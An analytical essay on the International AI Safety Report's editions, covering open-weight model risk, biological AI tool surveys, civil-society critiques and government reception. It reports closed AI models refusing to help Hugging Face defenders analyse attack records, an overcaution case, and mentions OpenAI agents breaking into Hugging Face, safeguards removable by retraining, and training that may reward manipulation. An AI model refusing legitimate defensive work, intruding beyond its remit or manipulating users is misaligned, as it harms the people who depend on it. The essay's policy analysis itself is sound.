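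A year later, Bengio and colleagues added that open models can serve speakers of minority languages and people in poor regions, and can let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. (India's technology minister called for "responsible openness" in a foreword.) They also added more risks. Attackers could study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and companies that built products on an open model would inherit its flaws.

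Marginal risk had been the subject of a consensus but was now described as "one approach". Bengio and colleagues called it complex in practice and warned that small increases could add up. They also defined it only as how much a release increases risk, so the definition no longer allowed for a decrease.

Neither full edition made marginal risk a test. The 2026 edition discusses the concept in a section on risk management, far from the misuse chapters. The chapter on biological weapons compares AI with the internet, but does not assess what an open model adds to the risk from a closed one. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk if a model is "not capable enough to be dangerous". This is a different standard, because it depends on what the model can do rather than on what else is available.

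The report also states that developers of open models "should not release models without evaluating risks", which is unusually close to an instruction for a report that recommends no policies. Few advocates would reject this, since Kapoor and colleagues also wanted better assessments. But it puts the burden of proof on the developer, while Kapoor and colleagues had put it mainly on those who propose restrictions.

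### Recall, safeguards and accumulation

Critics of open release have three main replies to the marginal-risk argument. The first is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Kapoor and colleagues agreed, noting that users can keep sharing copies directly with one another after the developer objects. But they argued that a permanent copy does no harm if the model adds no danger, and that society can often protect itself at a later stage, for example with better email filters, whoever has the weights.

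That answer is good for dangers that people understand before release but much weaker for others, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not account for risks nobody has thought of. A company that discovers a new danger in a closed model can withdraw the model the same day, while the developer of an open model has only one chance to get the release decision right. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm a model may eventually cause, because users can retrain it later.

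Recalling an open-weight model after its release may be partly feasible. Bengio and colleagues noted that websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which deters many casual wrongdoers but not determined ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* goes further and argues that a ban could work, because most people would need a hosting site to get a dangerous model or a cloud company's servers to run it. That argument is more plausible for the largest models than for image generators that run on a phone.

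Another reply is that users can remove an open model's safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples or deleting the code that blocks requests. Kapoor and colleagues accepted this as well, but objected to comparing open models with a closed model whose safeguards always work. People regularly trick closed models into answering forbidden questions, and most of the novices Zhang and colleagues studied had little difficulty with the safeguards.

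Developers can also make an open model safer before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues cited research in which models trained without harmful material resisted later tampering ten times better than models with defences added after training, though removing that material may also remove some useful knowledge. OpenAI retrained its own open models to behave harmfully and reported that the retrained models still did not reach its threshold for high capability.

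Even so, the difference in safeguards is large. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested how often models refuse dangerous questions about biology. The most cautious model refused almost all of them, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Even that figure may overstate the protection, since a determined user can retrain an open model to stop refusing.

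Advocates argue more convincingly that safeguards can block defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to analyse the records of the attack. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the models refused because their filters could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Stack's *OpenAI has tough questions to answer on Hugging Face attack* reported that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, repeated afterwards that unrestricted open models are vital for defence.

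In this incident, openness reduced a risk. The 2025 report's definition included that possibility, but the 2026 report's left it out. It is only one incident, though, and Hugging Face depends on open models for its business. Companies with closed models could also solve much of the problem by giving vetted security teams a version with fewer filters. A model that will analyse an attack for anyone who asks will probably help attackers too.

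The remaining reply is that small increases in risk accumulate. If a rule permitted any release that raised the risk of some harm by no more than 5% over what is already available, ten releases in a row could each add 5% and pass. The risk would end up about 63% higher than at the start, because each new model becomes part of the comparison for the next. Developers may also help one another to pass, since a company can always say that a rival's model already does the same thing.

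The framework partly addresses this concern. Kapoor and colleagues allowed analysts to choose other baselines, including hypothetical ones, so an analyst could compare every new model with the tools available in a fixed year. The fifth step also requires an estimate of how defences will improve, and if they improve by 5% between releases, the total need not rise. Closed releases accumulate in the same way, so the argument is partly about AI progress in general.

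Advocates of open-weight models rightly object that critics often fail to compare these models with existing alternatives, but the models' developers often skip this comparison too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations still do not make it systematically. Transformer complained that DeepSeek and Alibaba had released capable open models without presenting evaluations comparable to a competitor's. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which rejects a simple choice between open and closed models, found that safety practices differ widely between developers and that no standard is followed by all of them.

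### The survey of biological AI tools

The report's most specific figures on openness concern biological AI tools. Bengio and colleagues reported that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. They added that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguard.

The first two figures come from the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in 2025. Richard Moulange, who co-wrote it, also helped write the 2026 report. His co-author Sana Zakaria explained the method in a presentation (Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). The team found 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They narrowed these to 367 that might be among the most advanced, and then to 57 for assessment.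 They scored each one on how useful its abilities would be for misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the scores.

The percentages describe very few tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gave 13 of the 57 tools (23%) a red rating, for high concern, and 15 an amber one. The 61.5% refers to eight of those 13, so a different verdict on one tool would have changed that figure by almost eight percentage points.

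The team also chose the 57 tools partly to cover different tasks and designs, so 23% of all advanced tools would not necessarily get a red rating, let alone 23% of all 1,131.

The figure of 61.5% is even harder to interpret. Availability was part of the score, so an open tool was more likely to get a red rating than a closed tool with the same abilities. A reader would also need to know what share of the other 44 tools were open. If that share was also about 61.5%, openness would tell us little about which tools are dangerous.

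The ratings also do not measure marginal risk, which is how much a tool would add to the methods that trained biologists already use, or show whether anyone could turn a tool's designs into a working pathogen. Zakaria presented the index as a way to decide which tools to examine more closely, and recommended detailed testing and better threat analysis as the next steps. A red rating is still a good reason to look further. According to RAND, several of the red tools have functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic virus escape immunity.

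The 3% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage*, which the report cites. In it, Villalobos and Atanasov wrote that "fewer than 3%" of "over 360" models had safeguards. The report omits their observation that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. Many biological tools may need no safeguards, because they do nothing dangerous. The share of red-rated tools with safeguards would be more useful, but it can't be calculated from the two surveys because they cover different sets of tools.

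Later data support the finding that safeguards are rare. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, most of them catalogued automatically by language models. It found documented safeguards for 3.2% of the models, or 1.4% excluding the leading general-purpose chatbots. It did not check whether the safeguards worked.

The same database also casts doubt on the report's statement that most biological AI tools are open-weight. Epoch AI found released weights for only about 23% of the models in the database, although developers had published the code needed to run 58% of them. The two sources may cover different tools, and a small tool is fairly easy to rebuild from its code and data. Still, it would have been safer for the report to say that most of the tools are easy to access.

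### Open models in late 2026

When the 2026 report came out, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. SecureBio later put the gap at around four months. If open models improve at the rate that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated for security tasks in February 2026, a closed model with a twelve-month lead can handle tasks almost six times as long as an open one can. With a four-month lead, it can handle tasks only 1.8 times as long.

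As long as open models lag behind closed ones, they give attackers few new abilities. They mainly add freedom from refusals and monitoring, and the value of that freedom depends on how well companies guard their closed models. In early 2024, when closed models were weaker and easy to trick, an attacker gained little by switching to an open one. Since then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have added safeguards against biological misuse. By Kapoor and colleagues' reasoning, every improvement in those safeguards increases the marginal risk of an open model that has similar abilities but lacks the safeguards.

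This is the most serious problem for advocates of openness because it follows from their own framework. It is also a problem for those who rely on the safeguards on closed models, which may delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months.

National restrictions might not lengthen that period much. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the site's downloads over the previous year, more than any other country's. He also thought China could lead at the frontier of AI by 2027. An American ban could reach American hosting sites and cloud companies, as Tech Policy Press argued, but it could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model on a Chinese site.

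## Did civil society groups think present harms were pushed aside?

The disputes over biology, hacking and open models are mainly about what attackers may soon be able to do. Many civil society groups thought this emphasis drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming, and from documented abuse to speculative fears about weapons. They also complained that the word "misuse" implies that outside criminals are at fault, rather than the companies that build and sell the systems, and that technical fixes take the place of rights, law and liability.

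The misuse chapters gave weapons less space in 2026 than in 2025, so coverage of weapons did not crowd out coverage of abuse there. But the 2026 report dropped the sections on several other documented harms, and its chapter on fake sexual images has little about companies' duties or the role of the courts.

Most of the criticism applies to the report only indirectly, because groups such as Access Now and Amnesty International were writing about summits, regulation or the industry as a whole. An engineer wrote the fullest direct response.

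### Dobbe's critique

Roel Dobbe replied to the 2025 report about a week after it came out, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). He works at Delft University of Technology on system safety, a discipline that has dealt with the hazards of software-based systems for decades. He was an early researcher at the AI Now Institute, an American group critical of large technology companies.

Dobbe mainly argues that safety is a property of whole systems, not of models. A system includes the model and its software, the people who use it, the organisation's rules and the setting. A model can be reliable on its own, meaning it consistently does what its designers intended, but nobody can tell whether it is safe by examining only the model. Weather models make mistakes, yet flying remains safe because new measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes. Facial recognition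 that works perfectly can still do grave harm if someone uses it to marginalise a group.

The facial recognition example is a case of misuse, and a more accurate model would make it worse. Dobbe thought the 2025 report's glossary left little room for such cases. The glossary defined a system as AI models plus components such as content filters, but not users, and safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs. He objected that these definitions hide other ways to intervene, such as protocols, training requirements and bans.

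Voice-cloning scams illustrate his point. A developer can try to stop its model from imitating people without their permission, but a criminal can switch to another model. The victim's bank can stop the theft, however good the imitation is, by delaying large payments to new accounts and calling the customer first.

However, the misuse chapters are broader than the glossary. Bengio discussed features of the wider system, including the materials and skilled work that a biological weapon requires, the difficulty of getting propaganda in front of an audience, and the slow repair of old software. Dobbe chose not to discuss individual risks, so he did not consider whether the chapters already did some of what he wanted.

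He also complained that the report did not explain how complete its list of risks was, or how the contributors had decided what to include. This matters for misuse because the four subjects determine which abuses get a full assessment. Third, he objected that the remedies were mainly technical. The 2025 report's section on managing risk was titled "Technical approaches to risk management".

Some of Dobbe's other points have little to do with misuse, including his warnings about the environmental impact of ever larger models and about developers who shift responsibility for malfunctions onto users. His boldest conclusion, that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, is also less useful here. (He had said the same of "frontier models" in an earlier opinion piece for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.) He suggested that many safety-critical organisations should use simpler systems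 instead, but a hospital that did so would not stop a blackmailer from using general-purpose AI.

Dobbe called the report's main conclusions comprehensive and informative, and agreed that existing tests often miss hazards because they differ from real conditions. He welcomed its attention to competitive pressure and to how much more companies know about their systems than governments do. He was also encouraged that the report mentioned system safety, although the executive summary did not.

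The next edition was somewhat closer to his position. Bengio and colleagues removed the word "technical" from the title of the part on managing risk and added an eight-page section on how society can withstand and recover from harm. Dobbe was an informal reviewer of that edition. Shalaleh Rismani, a core writer, and AJung Moon, another informal reviewer, had written a paper with him on analysing hazards in AI systems. The published lists of contributors do not show whether any of the three prompted the changes.

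### Did weapons take space from documented abuse?

The contents pages of the two full editions allow a rough test of the complaint that present harms were crowded out. The table lists the page counts for each section on misuse and for the sections on other risks that the 2026 report dropped.

| Section | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | 5 | 5 |
| Influence | 5 | 7 |
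| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| **All misuse** | **26** | **26** |
| Bias | 8 | No section |
| Global divide in AI research | 4 | No section |
| Market concentration | 5 | No section |
| Environment | 11 | No section |
| Privacy | 5 | No section |
| Copyright | 5 | No section |
| **Whole chapter on risks** | **96** | **52** |

Between the two editions, biological and chemical weapons fell from 35% of the misuse pages to 27%, while fake content stayed at 19% and the extra space went to influence. Both editions also cover fake content first among the misuse subjects, and Bengio and colleagues called such harms "well-documented" in the 2026 executive summary. This is good evidence against the claim that the misuse chapters neglect present abuse in favour of weapons.

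The complaint is much stronger for the risk chapter as a whole. Misuse took up 27% of the chapter in 2025 and 50% in 2026, although its page count did not increase. The chapter shrank mainly because the 2026 edition dropped six sections that had filled 38 pages. It also moved the eight-page section on open-weight models to the part on managing risk. A subject that loses its whole section has clearly lost attention, even though page counts are a crude measure and pages in the two editions may hold different amounts of text.

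Bengio and colleagues said they narrowed the scope because a rigorous review would be most valuable for "emerging risks", where scientific understanding is most limited, and because they wanted to complement broader work such as that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. (Manushya Foundation's *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* called the panel's creation redundant.) Bengio wrote in the foreword that the change followed "extensive consultation", but did not say whom the team had consulted.

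This partly answers Dobbe's question about how the contributors chose the risks. It also means the report can leave out a harm because researchers understand it well. That is a defensible way to divide up scientific work, but a minister who reads only this report may conclude that the missing harms matter less.

The team also applied the rule inconsistently. In 2025, Bengio had listed the harms that were "already well established": scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, biased outputs, unreliable systems and violations of privacy. A year later, the team had dropped the sections on bias and privacy but kept those on the other harms. It may have been following the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, the declaration counted misuse among the risks at the frontier of AI, and fairness and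 privacy among AI's broader impacts.

The 2026 edition dropped the 2025 section on privacy, which had warned that malicious actors could use AI to work out sensitive facts about particular people from large amounts of data. Bengio had found no evidence that AI was causing widespread violations of privacy, so this form of misuse was the kind of uncertain risk that the 2026 edition was supposed to cover.

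The shorter summaries also favour future dangers. The page of key developments at the front of the 2026 report mentions biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not fraud or sexual images. This may be because the page lists changes since the previous edition, but the chapter on fake content reports changes too.

There is a similar imbalance in the research. Active Site observed 153 people for eight weeks to find out whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues cited a study of 17 educators as evidence of concern about fake sexual images in American schools. They also had the survey of more than 16,000 people about intimate images and a finding that 15% of British adults said they had seen pornographic deepfakes, but they could not say how common the abuse was in schools. Even a well-documented harm can be poorly measured, which is a good reason to keep studying it.

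### Is attention a limited resource?

The broader complaint is that talk of catastrophe distracts society from present harms. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (July 2024), Domínguez Hernández and colleagues described a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers had documented and the mainly hypothetical issues at the centre of influential international initiatives. They attributed the gap to private interests, geopolitics and unequal power.

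Warnings of an AI catastrophe do not seem to distract the public from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that people who encountered such warnings became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of concern. It is much weaker evidence about governments and funders, which have fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that compares the two works, leaves open whether warnings of catastrophe affect institutions' agendas, funding or choice of experts.

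*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains how present harms could be pushed aside. If an institution defines safety as the prevention of catastrophe, it will automatically give low priority to research on lesser harms and exclude the people who know most about them. Someone studying a present system would have to show that the work reduced the risk of a future catastrophe. The paper argues that this would also make catastrophes harder to prevent, because small and large harms often have related causes.

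*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is more sceptical and questions each step of the argument about distraction. For example, critics say that warnings of catastrophe increase hype and investment, which draw effort away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings, and more investment does not necessarily mean less work on present harms.

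The International AI Safety Report states that it narrowed its scope and names the subjects it left out, but the page counts do not show that any government did less about bias or privacy as a result.

### Are the companies responsible too?

The report's definition of misuse depends on the intention to cause harm. That suits the case of a criminal who tricks an ordinary chatbot into writing a fraudulent email, but not "nudify" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The chapter on fake content reports that the vast majority of these apps explicitly target women. A boy who uses one on a classmate is using it for the purpose it was made for, so the company that sold it to him shares the blame.

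The responsibility of companies that sell general-purpose tools is less clear, because most of their customers do nothing wrong. But Fadumo Osman, a technology strategist who has tested models for Anthropic, blamed companies that deploy AI without adequate safety measures, transparency or accountability. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (Osman, 2026) describes how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexual images of Muslim women without their hijabs. The essay also strongly defends the 2026 report, so concern about present abuse does not always go with hostility to the report's wider warnings.

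Some of the report's evidence supports Osman. Bengio and colleagues cited a 2023 study that found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators. They also wrote that removing sexual content from training data was emerging as an effective way to make intimate images harder to produce. Both findings concern decisions that developers make long before a criminal uses the model. Yet the chapter presents removing sexual content as one safeguard among many and does not discuss who should be held responsible for leaving it in.

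Dobbe's argument about malfunctions can be extended to these cases. He wrote that developers can foresee failures that an ordinary user cannot, and that focusing on users' intentions may shift the blame onto people who had no reasonable way to prevent the harm. With misuse, the user does intend the harm and deserves much of the blame. But if a developer knows that people will use its image tool to undress women, it can foresee the abuse and shares the blame.

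A company may also supply whoever is deliberately doing the harm. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that a fixation on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had hidden the use of commercial AI for military surveillance and targeting. Two of them work at the AI Now Institute and the third at Signal, the messaging service. They pointed out that companies train their models on personal data, which armed forces could use to find and track people. They thought the usual proposals would not help, because rules that apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power exempt the systems that armies already use. Securing a model's weights would not solve the problem either, they argued, since an attacker can extract some training data without them.

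They recommended removing personal data from the training of commercial models and perhaps keeping such models out of military systems. This argument falls outside the scope of the report, which excludes military uses. Excluding them makes the project more manageable, but it also means that "misuse" mostly suggests criminals and hostile states, and rarely a company's paying customers.

*Mind the Gap* has weaker evidence about general-purpose AI than about AI as a whole. Its most serious examples are Israeli systems that contributed to civilian deaths in Gaza, and Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledged that these are not general-purpose models. Most of their examples of commercial models in war were proposals or advertisements, so by their own standard, some of the danger they described was as hypothetical in 2024 as the weapons they thought got too much attention.

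Amnesty International went further and argued that the harm begins before anyone uses the product. In *Unlawful by design*, it said that generative AI systems built on data unlawfully collected from the web depend on mass invasions of privacy and are incompatible with human rights law, and it called for a prohibition. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered how companies collect data in its sections on privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition has no obvious place for the subject, since collecting data is neither misuse by a customer nor a malfunction.

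The report does criticise companies in places. In the 2026 chapter on influence, Bengio and colleagues wrote that products designed to keep people engaged can encourage psychological dependence and dangerous behaviour. They noted that companies were starting to put sponsored content into chatbot conversations, and that common training methods might reward a model for manipulating its users. Elsewhere they wrote that competition can lead developers to put speed ahead of managing risk. The chapter on fake content would have been better if it had examined companies' decisions in the same way.

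### Can technical fixes replace rights and law?

Objections to a mainly technical idea of safety predate the report. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. They noted that companies were paying for safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, objected to the language of risk itself. On its page *Artificial Intelligence*, which includes its case for basing European law on "rights, not risks", it warned against replacing legal protections with companies' assessments of their own products. A company that manages risk tries to make fake sexual images rarer, but a legal right lets a victim demand compensation and the image's removal from a website, however rare such images are. Ireland's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel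 had also asked for an assessment based on human rights.

The 2026 chapter on fake content gives this complaint considerable support. Its section on remedies covers detection tools, warning labels, filters, restricted access, hidden watermarks and logs of what models produce. It mentions "standards and policies" only as a setting in which these tools might work better together. It does not discuss criminal penalties, duties to remove images or compensation for victims.

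According to the same chapter, the tools are not very effective. In one study, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%. Deepfake detectors perform about 50% worse on real-world examples than on researchers' usual tests. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledged that some content, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful even when everyone knows it is fake. Labels don't help those victims, so the chapter's own evidence makes the absence of legal remedies harder to justify.

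Although Bengio and colleagues do not recommend policies, they could have reviewed evidence on whether removal laws work, just as they assessed watermarks without recommending that governments require them. They did report that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn companies' voluntary risk management practices into legal requirements.

Some groups wanted both stronger safety measures and stronger legal ones. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that the institute, a British research body, found that tests of a model cannot establish whether the products built on it are safe. Yet the institute evidently did not regard safety as a distraction, since before the Paris summit in February 2025 it complained that the agenda lacked the safety commitments of earlier summits, according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute*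 (2025).

Access Now's *AI Action Summit* criticised the same event for different reasons, saying that the organisers had given technology companies the platform, had invited few civil society groups, especially from the global South, and had not made human rights central. It did not mention the 2025 report.

Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa argued in Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that many safety measures assume working courts, strong data protection authorities and a press able to expose failures. A company's published report on its risks can lead to consequences where those institutions exist, but elsewhere it may change nothing or create new harms. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that risks may take different forms in different countries, but Orembo's argument is that safety measures may also work differently.

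### Who commented on the drafts?

Some of these critics had a chance to influence the report. Nineteen civil society organisations reviewed the 2025 edition. Thirty reviewed the 2026 edition, as did eighteen companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation reviewed both editions. The 2026 reviewers also included the African Centre for Technology Studies and India's Digital Futures Lab.

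"Civil society" is broad here, since the 2026 list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. Neither list includes the AI Now Institute, Access Now, Amnesty International or the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. The lists do not show whether the organisers invited these groups, but their absence fits an earlier complaint in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* that policy discussions treated a narrow part of the AI industry as the main experts on risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Nelson also signed that statement, and both later advised on the report.

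Chinasa Okolo contributed to the report and later criticised the AI safety field in general, though not the report itself. In Brookings' *Examining advanced AI capabilities and risks*, Okolo described writing about bias and the neglect of non-Western languages and cultures for the interim report. Okolo was also in the writing group for the 2025 edition. Two weeks after it came out, Okolo wrote in Brookings' *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through global majority perspectives* that the dominant discussion of AI safety often favoured "abstract future scenarios" over harm to marginalised communities.

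The 2026 edition has no section on bias, and Okolo is not among its writers. Deborah Raji, known for work on auditing AI systems, and Emma Strubell, known for work on AI's energy use, are also not among them. This looks like the exclusion that *What Is AI Safety?* predicted, although a team needs fewer specialists in subjects it no longer covers. The new writers included Rismani, whose work with Dobbe treats safety as both a social and a technical matter.

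Okolo and Mubarak Raji (2026) argued in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that Western governments and companies still dominated the rules for AI and often sidelined other countries' priorities. Some of the report's advisers were trying to change that. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab opened the launch of a network on trustworthy AI for the global South at the summit in India where the 2026 report was due to be presented, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. The speakers included Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the panel for the 2025 report.

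## How did governments receive and use the report?

British and Indian ministers welcomed the 2026 report, and 29 countries, including China, nominated advisers to it, but there is little sign that any government based a policy on the misuse chapters. The United States declined to back that edition. Four months later, it took some of the year's most forceful action against AI-assisted hacking, one of the dangers those chapters describe, but it appears to have been responding to a new Anthropic model rather than to the report.

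Formal backing commits a government to very little. The government nominates a member of the Expert Advisory Panel and appears in the list of countries at the front of the report, and a disclaimer in each edition leaves it free to disagree with any sentence. Using the report takes more than backing it, because an official would have to change a rule, a budget or a testing programme in response to a finding about, say, AI-generated scams.

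### What ministers chose to stress

In a statement for the press release from the Office of the Chair, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's Minister for AI and Online Safety, called trust and confidence in AI "crucial to unlocking its full potential" and mentioned better public services, new jobs and life-changing innovations before turning to safety. Narayan's foreword to the report likewise emphasised adoption and growth. Neither the statement nor the foreword mentions weapons, hacking, fraud or fake images.

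Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote more about method, picking out tests of models, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and developers' "if-then" promises to add safeguards. He also called the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks. For India and other countries in the global South, he linked safety to inclusion, capable institutions and fair access to data and computing power.

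India's priorities were wider than the report's. In the foreword, Vaishnaw wrote that the edition reviewed AI's effects on labour markets, human autonomy and the concentration of power. The report has separate sections on the first two subjects but omits the 2025 edition's section on market concentration.

The ministers disputed none of the findings but did not endorse any particular finding on misuse. Both also had reasons to praise the report, since Britain had commissioned it and India was about to host the summit where its writers would present it. The 2025 report also had a joint foreword from Britain and that year's host, France, in which Peter Kyle and Clara Chappaz wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety".

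Australia's government promoted the findings to its own public. The industry department's page, *International AI safety report 2026*, names the country's nominee, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, and lists the Australian organisations that contributed. It uses cyberattacks as its example of malicious use and doesn't mention biological weapons. The department also concluded that uncertainty about AI's progress showed a further need for developers, researchers and policymakers to manage risk, which is closer to advice than anything in the passage it was summarising. Nominees were to "share and promote the findings" at home, according to the British government's list of panel members, updated in July 2025.

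### The European Union and China

The European Union and China both remained among the nominating governments in 2026. The EU's nominee to the panel for the 2025 report was Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office, part of the body that proposes and helps enforce EU law. China's was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their participation suggests that both governments thought the exercise worthwhile, but it does not show that either accepts the report's findings on, for example, state-sponsored hackers.

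Governments' statements at other meetings suggest what they wanted from this kind of science. At a United Nations dialogue on AI in July 2026, a senior European Commission official said that governments needed trustworthy evidence from independent scientists and should not compete to weaken their standards (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The statement supports the kind of work that Bengio's team does, but only indirectly supports the team's conclusions.

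China put more weight on helping poorer countries develop and use AI. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that China wanted this to be a "core issue" for the UN's scientific panel. China was also creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had signed up to by the summer of 2026. This suggests that misuse was not the main reason for China's interest in international work on AI, though none of it conflicts with the misuse chapters.

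The EU's AI Act contains rules for general-purpose AI, but these should not be credited to the report. European governments were already arguing over the Act's treatment of general-purpose models in 2023, before the interim report came out. Some of the Act's transparency rules took effect in August 2026. The EU also delayed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months that year, which should not be attributed to the report either.

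### From Paris to Delhi

The Paris summit of February 2025 was the first test of whether the full report could influence leaders. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a meeting that focused on economic opportunity and ended with investment pledges worth more than a hundred billion. US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's closing statement, which discussed the ethics of AI.

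France began planning the summit well before Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and before the report was finished, so the agenda was not a judgement on the report. Kraus traces the French government's change of attitude to 2023, when it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose AI, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral. American pressure added to a change that had already begun.

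Britain refused to sign the summit's text but still supported the scientific review presented there. A British minister had signed the report's foreword only weeks earlier, and Britain continued to run the report's secretariat. A government's refusal to sign the text therefore does not necessarily mean that it rejected the report.

Soon after the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. It announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. Kraus accepts that the change could be mostly branding. The institute continued to test models for risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons, for which "security" is arguably a better word than "safety". The new name fits less well with the harm that fake sexual images do to individuals.

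There is no direct evidence that the institute's new priorities shaped the 2026 edition, although the institute provides part of the report's secretariat and the edition dropped the section on bias. The misuse chapters give some reason to doubt it, because the chapter on influence grew even though the institute had retreated from misinformation.

In June 2025, the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". It did not mention deepfake fraud or biological threats either, though the 2025 report had covered both at length. All seven governments had nominated advisers to the report. Their omission of its main concerns may be the clearest sign that backing it required little of them.

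The mood in Delhi a year later was friendlier, at least in the session about the report. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records the 20 February discussion, which included Bengio, Singapore's minister for digital development Josephine Teo, the head of Britain's institute and one of the report's senior advisers.

Teo gave the fullest account of how a government might use such findings. She pointed out that Singapore does not build aircraft, but cannot run a busy airport without caring how others build and maintain them. Similarly, a country that buys its AI from abroad still needs to understand the risks. She wanted officials to turn the science into "operable guardrails", such as standards and laws, but warned that poorly targeted rules could lead citizens to believe falsely that they were safe.

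Teo's own example, which concerned misuse, was a law Singapore passed in 2025. It requires online services to remove harmful images, including AI-generated ones that target women and children, once someone has notified them. The 2026 chapter on fake content, which appeared after the law was passed, leaves out legal remedies of this sort.

Bengio acknowledged at the same session that there was a gap between the evidence and policy decisions. He suggested scientists could set out possible policies and their likely consequences without choosing among them. A minister who reads that AI's effect on cyberattacks "remains uncertain" learns little about whether to spend money on hospital software or on tests of new models. A list of options would at least show which uncertainties affect the choice.

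### Is there any evidence of use?

The best evidence of the report's influence concerns which subjects governments discuss. In July 2026, Brookings, an American think tank, helped run an international dialogue at which participants saw growing agreement about AI's risks. Tanner and colleagues report that the participants attributed this partly to the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's first report, which both raised concerns about biosecurity, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. But the organisers kept the speakers anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many spoke for governments. Governments could also agree on the risks and still be far from agreeing on what to do about them.

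The report may also have influenced research priorities in Singapore. After a meeting of scientists in May 2026, Singapore's AI safety institute published the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which cites the growth of misuse as one reason for revising the previous year's list. This is weak evidence of the report's influence, because by then governments could have learned about that growth from company disclosures, their own security agencies or the news.

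In the United States, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the government, used the report more openly than the government did. Its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes the 2026 report's definition of misuse, which includes help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks, to explain why Congress should regulate the most advanced models.

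### The American refusal

American officials had taken part from the start. The 2025 report listed Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce on its panel. The writers finished that edition in December 2024, while Joe Biden was president. By the Paris summit, Trump was president and Vance was telling other governments that heavy restrictions could paralyse a promising technology.

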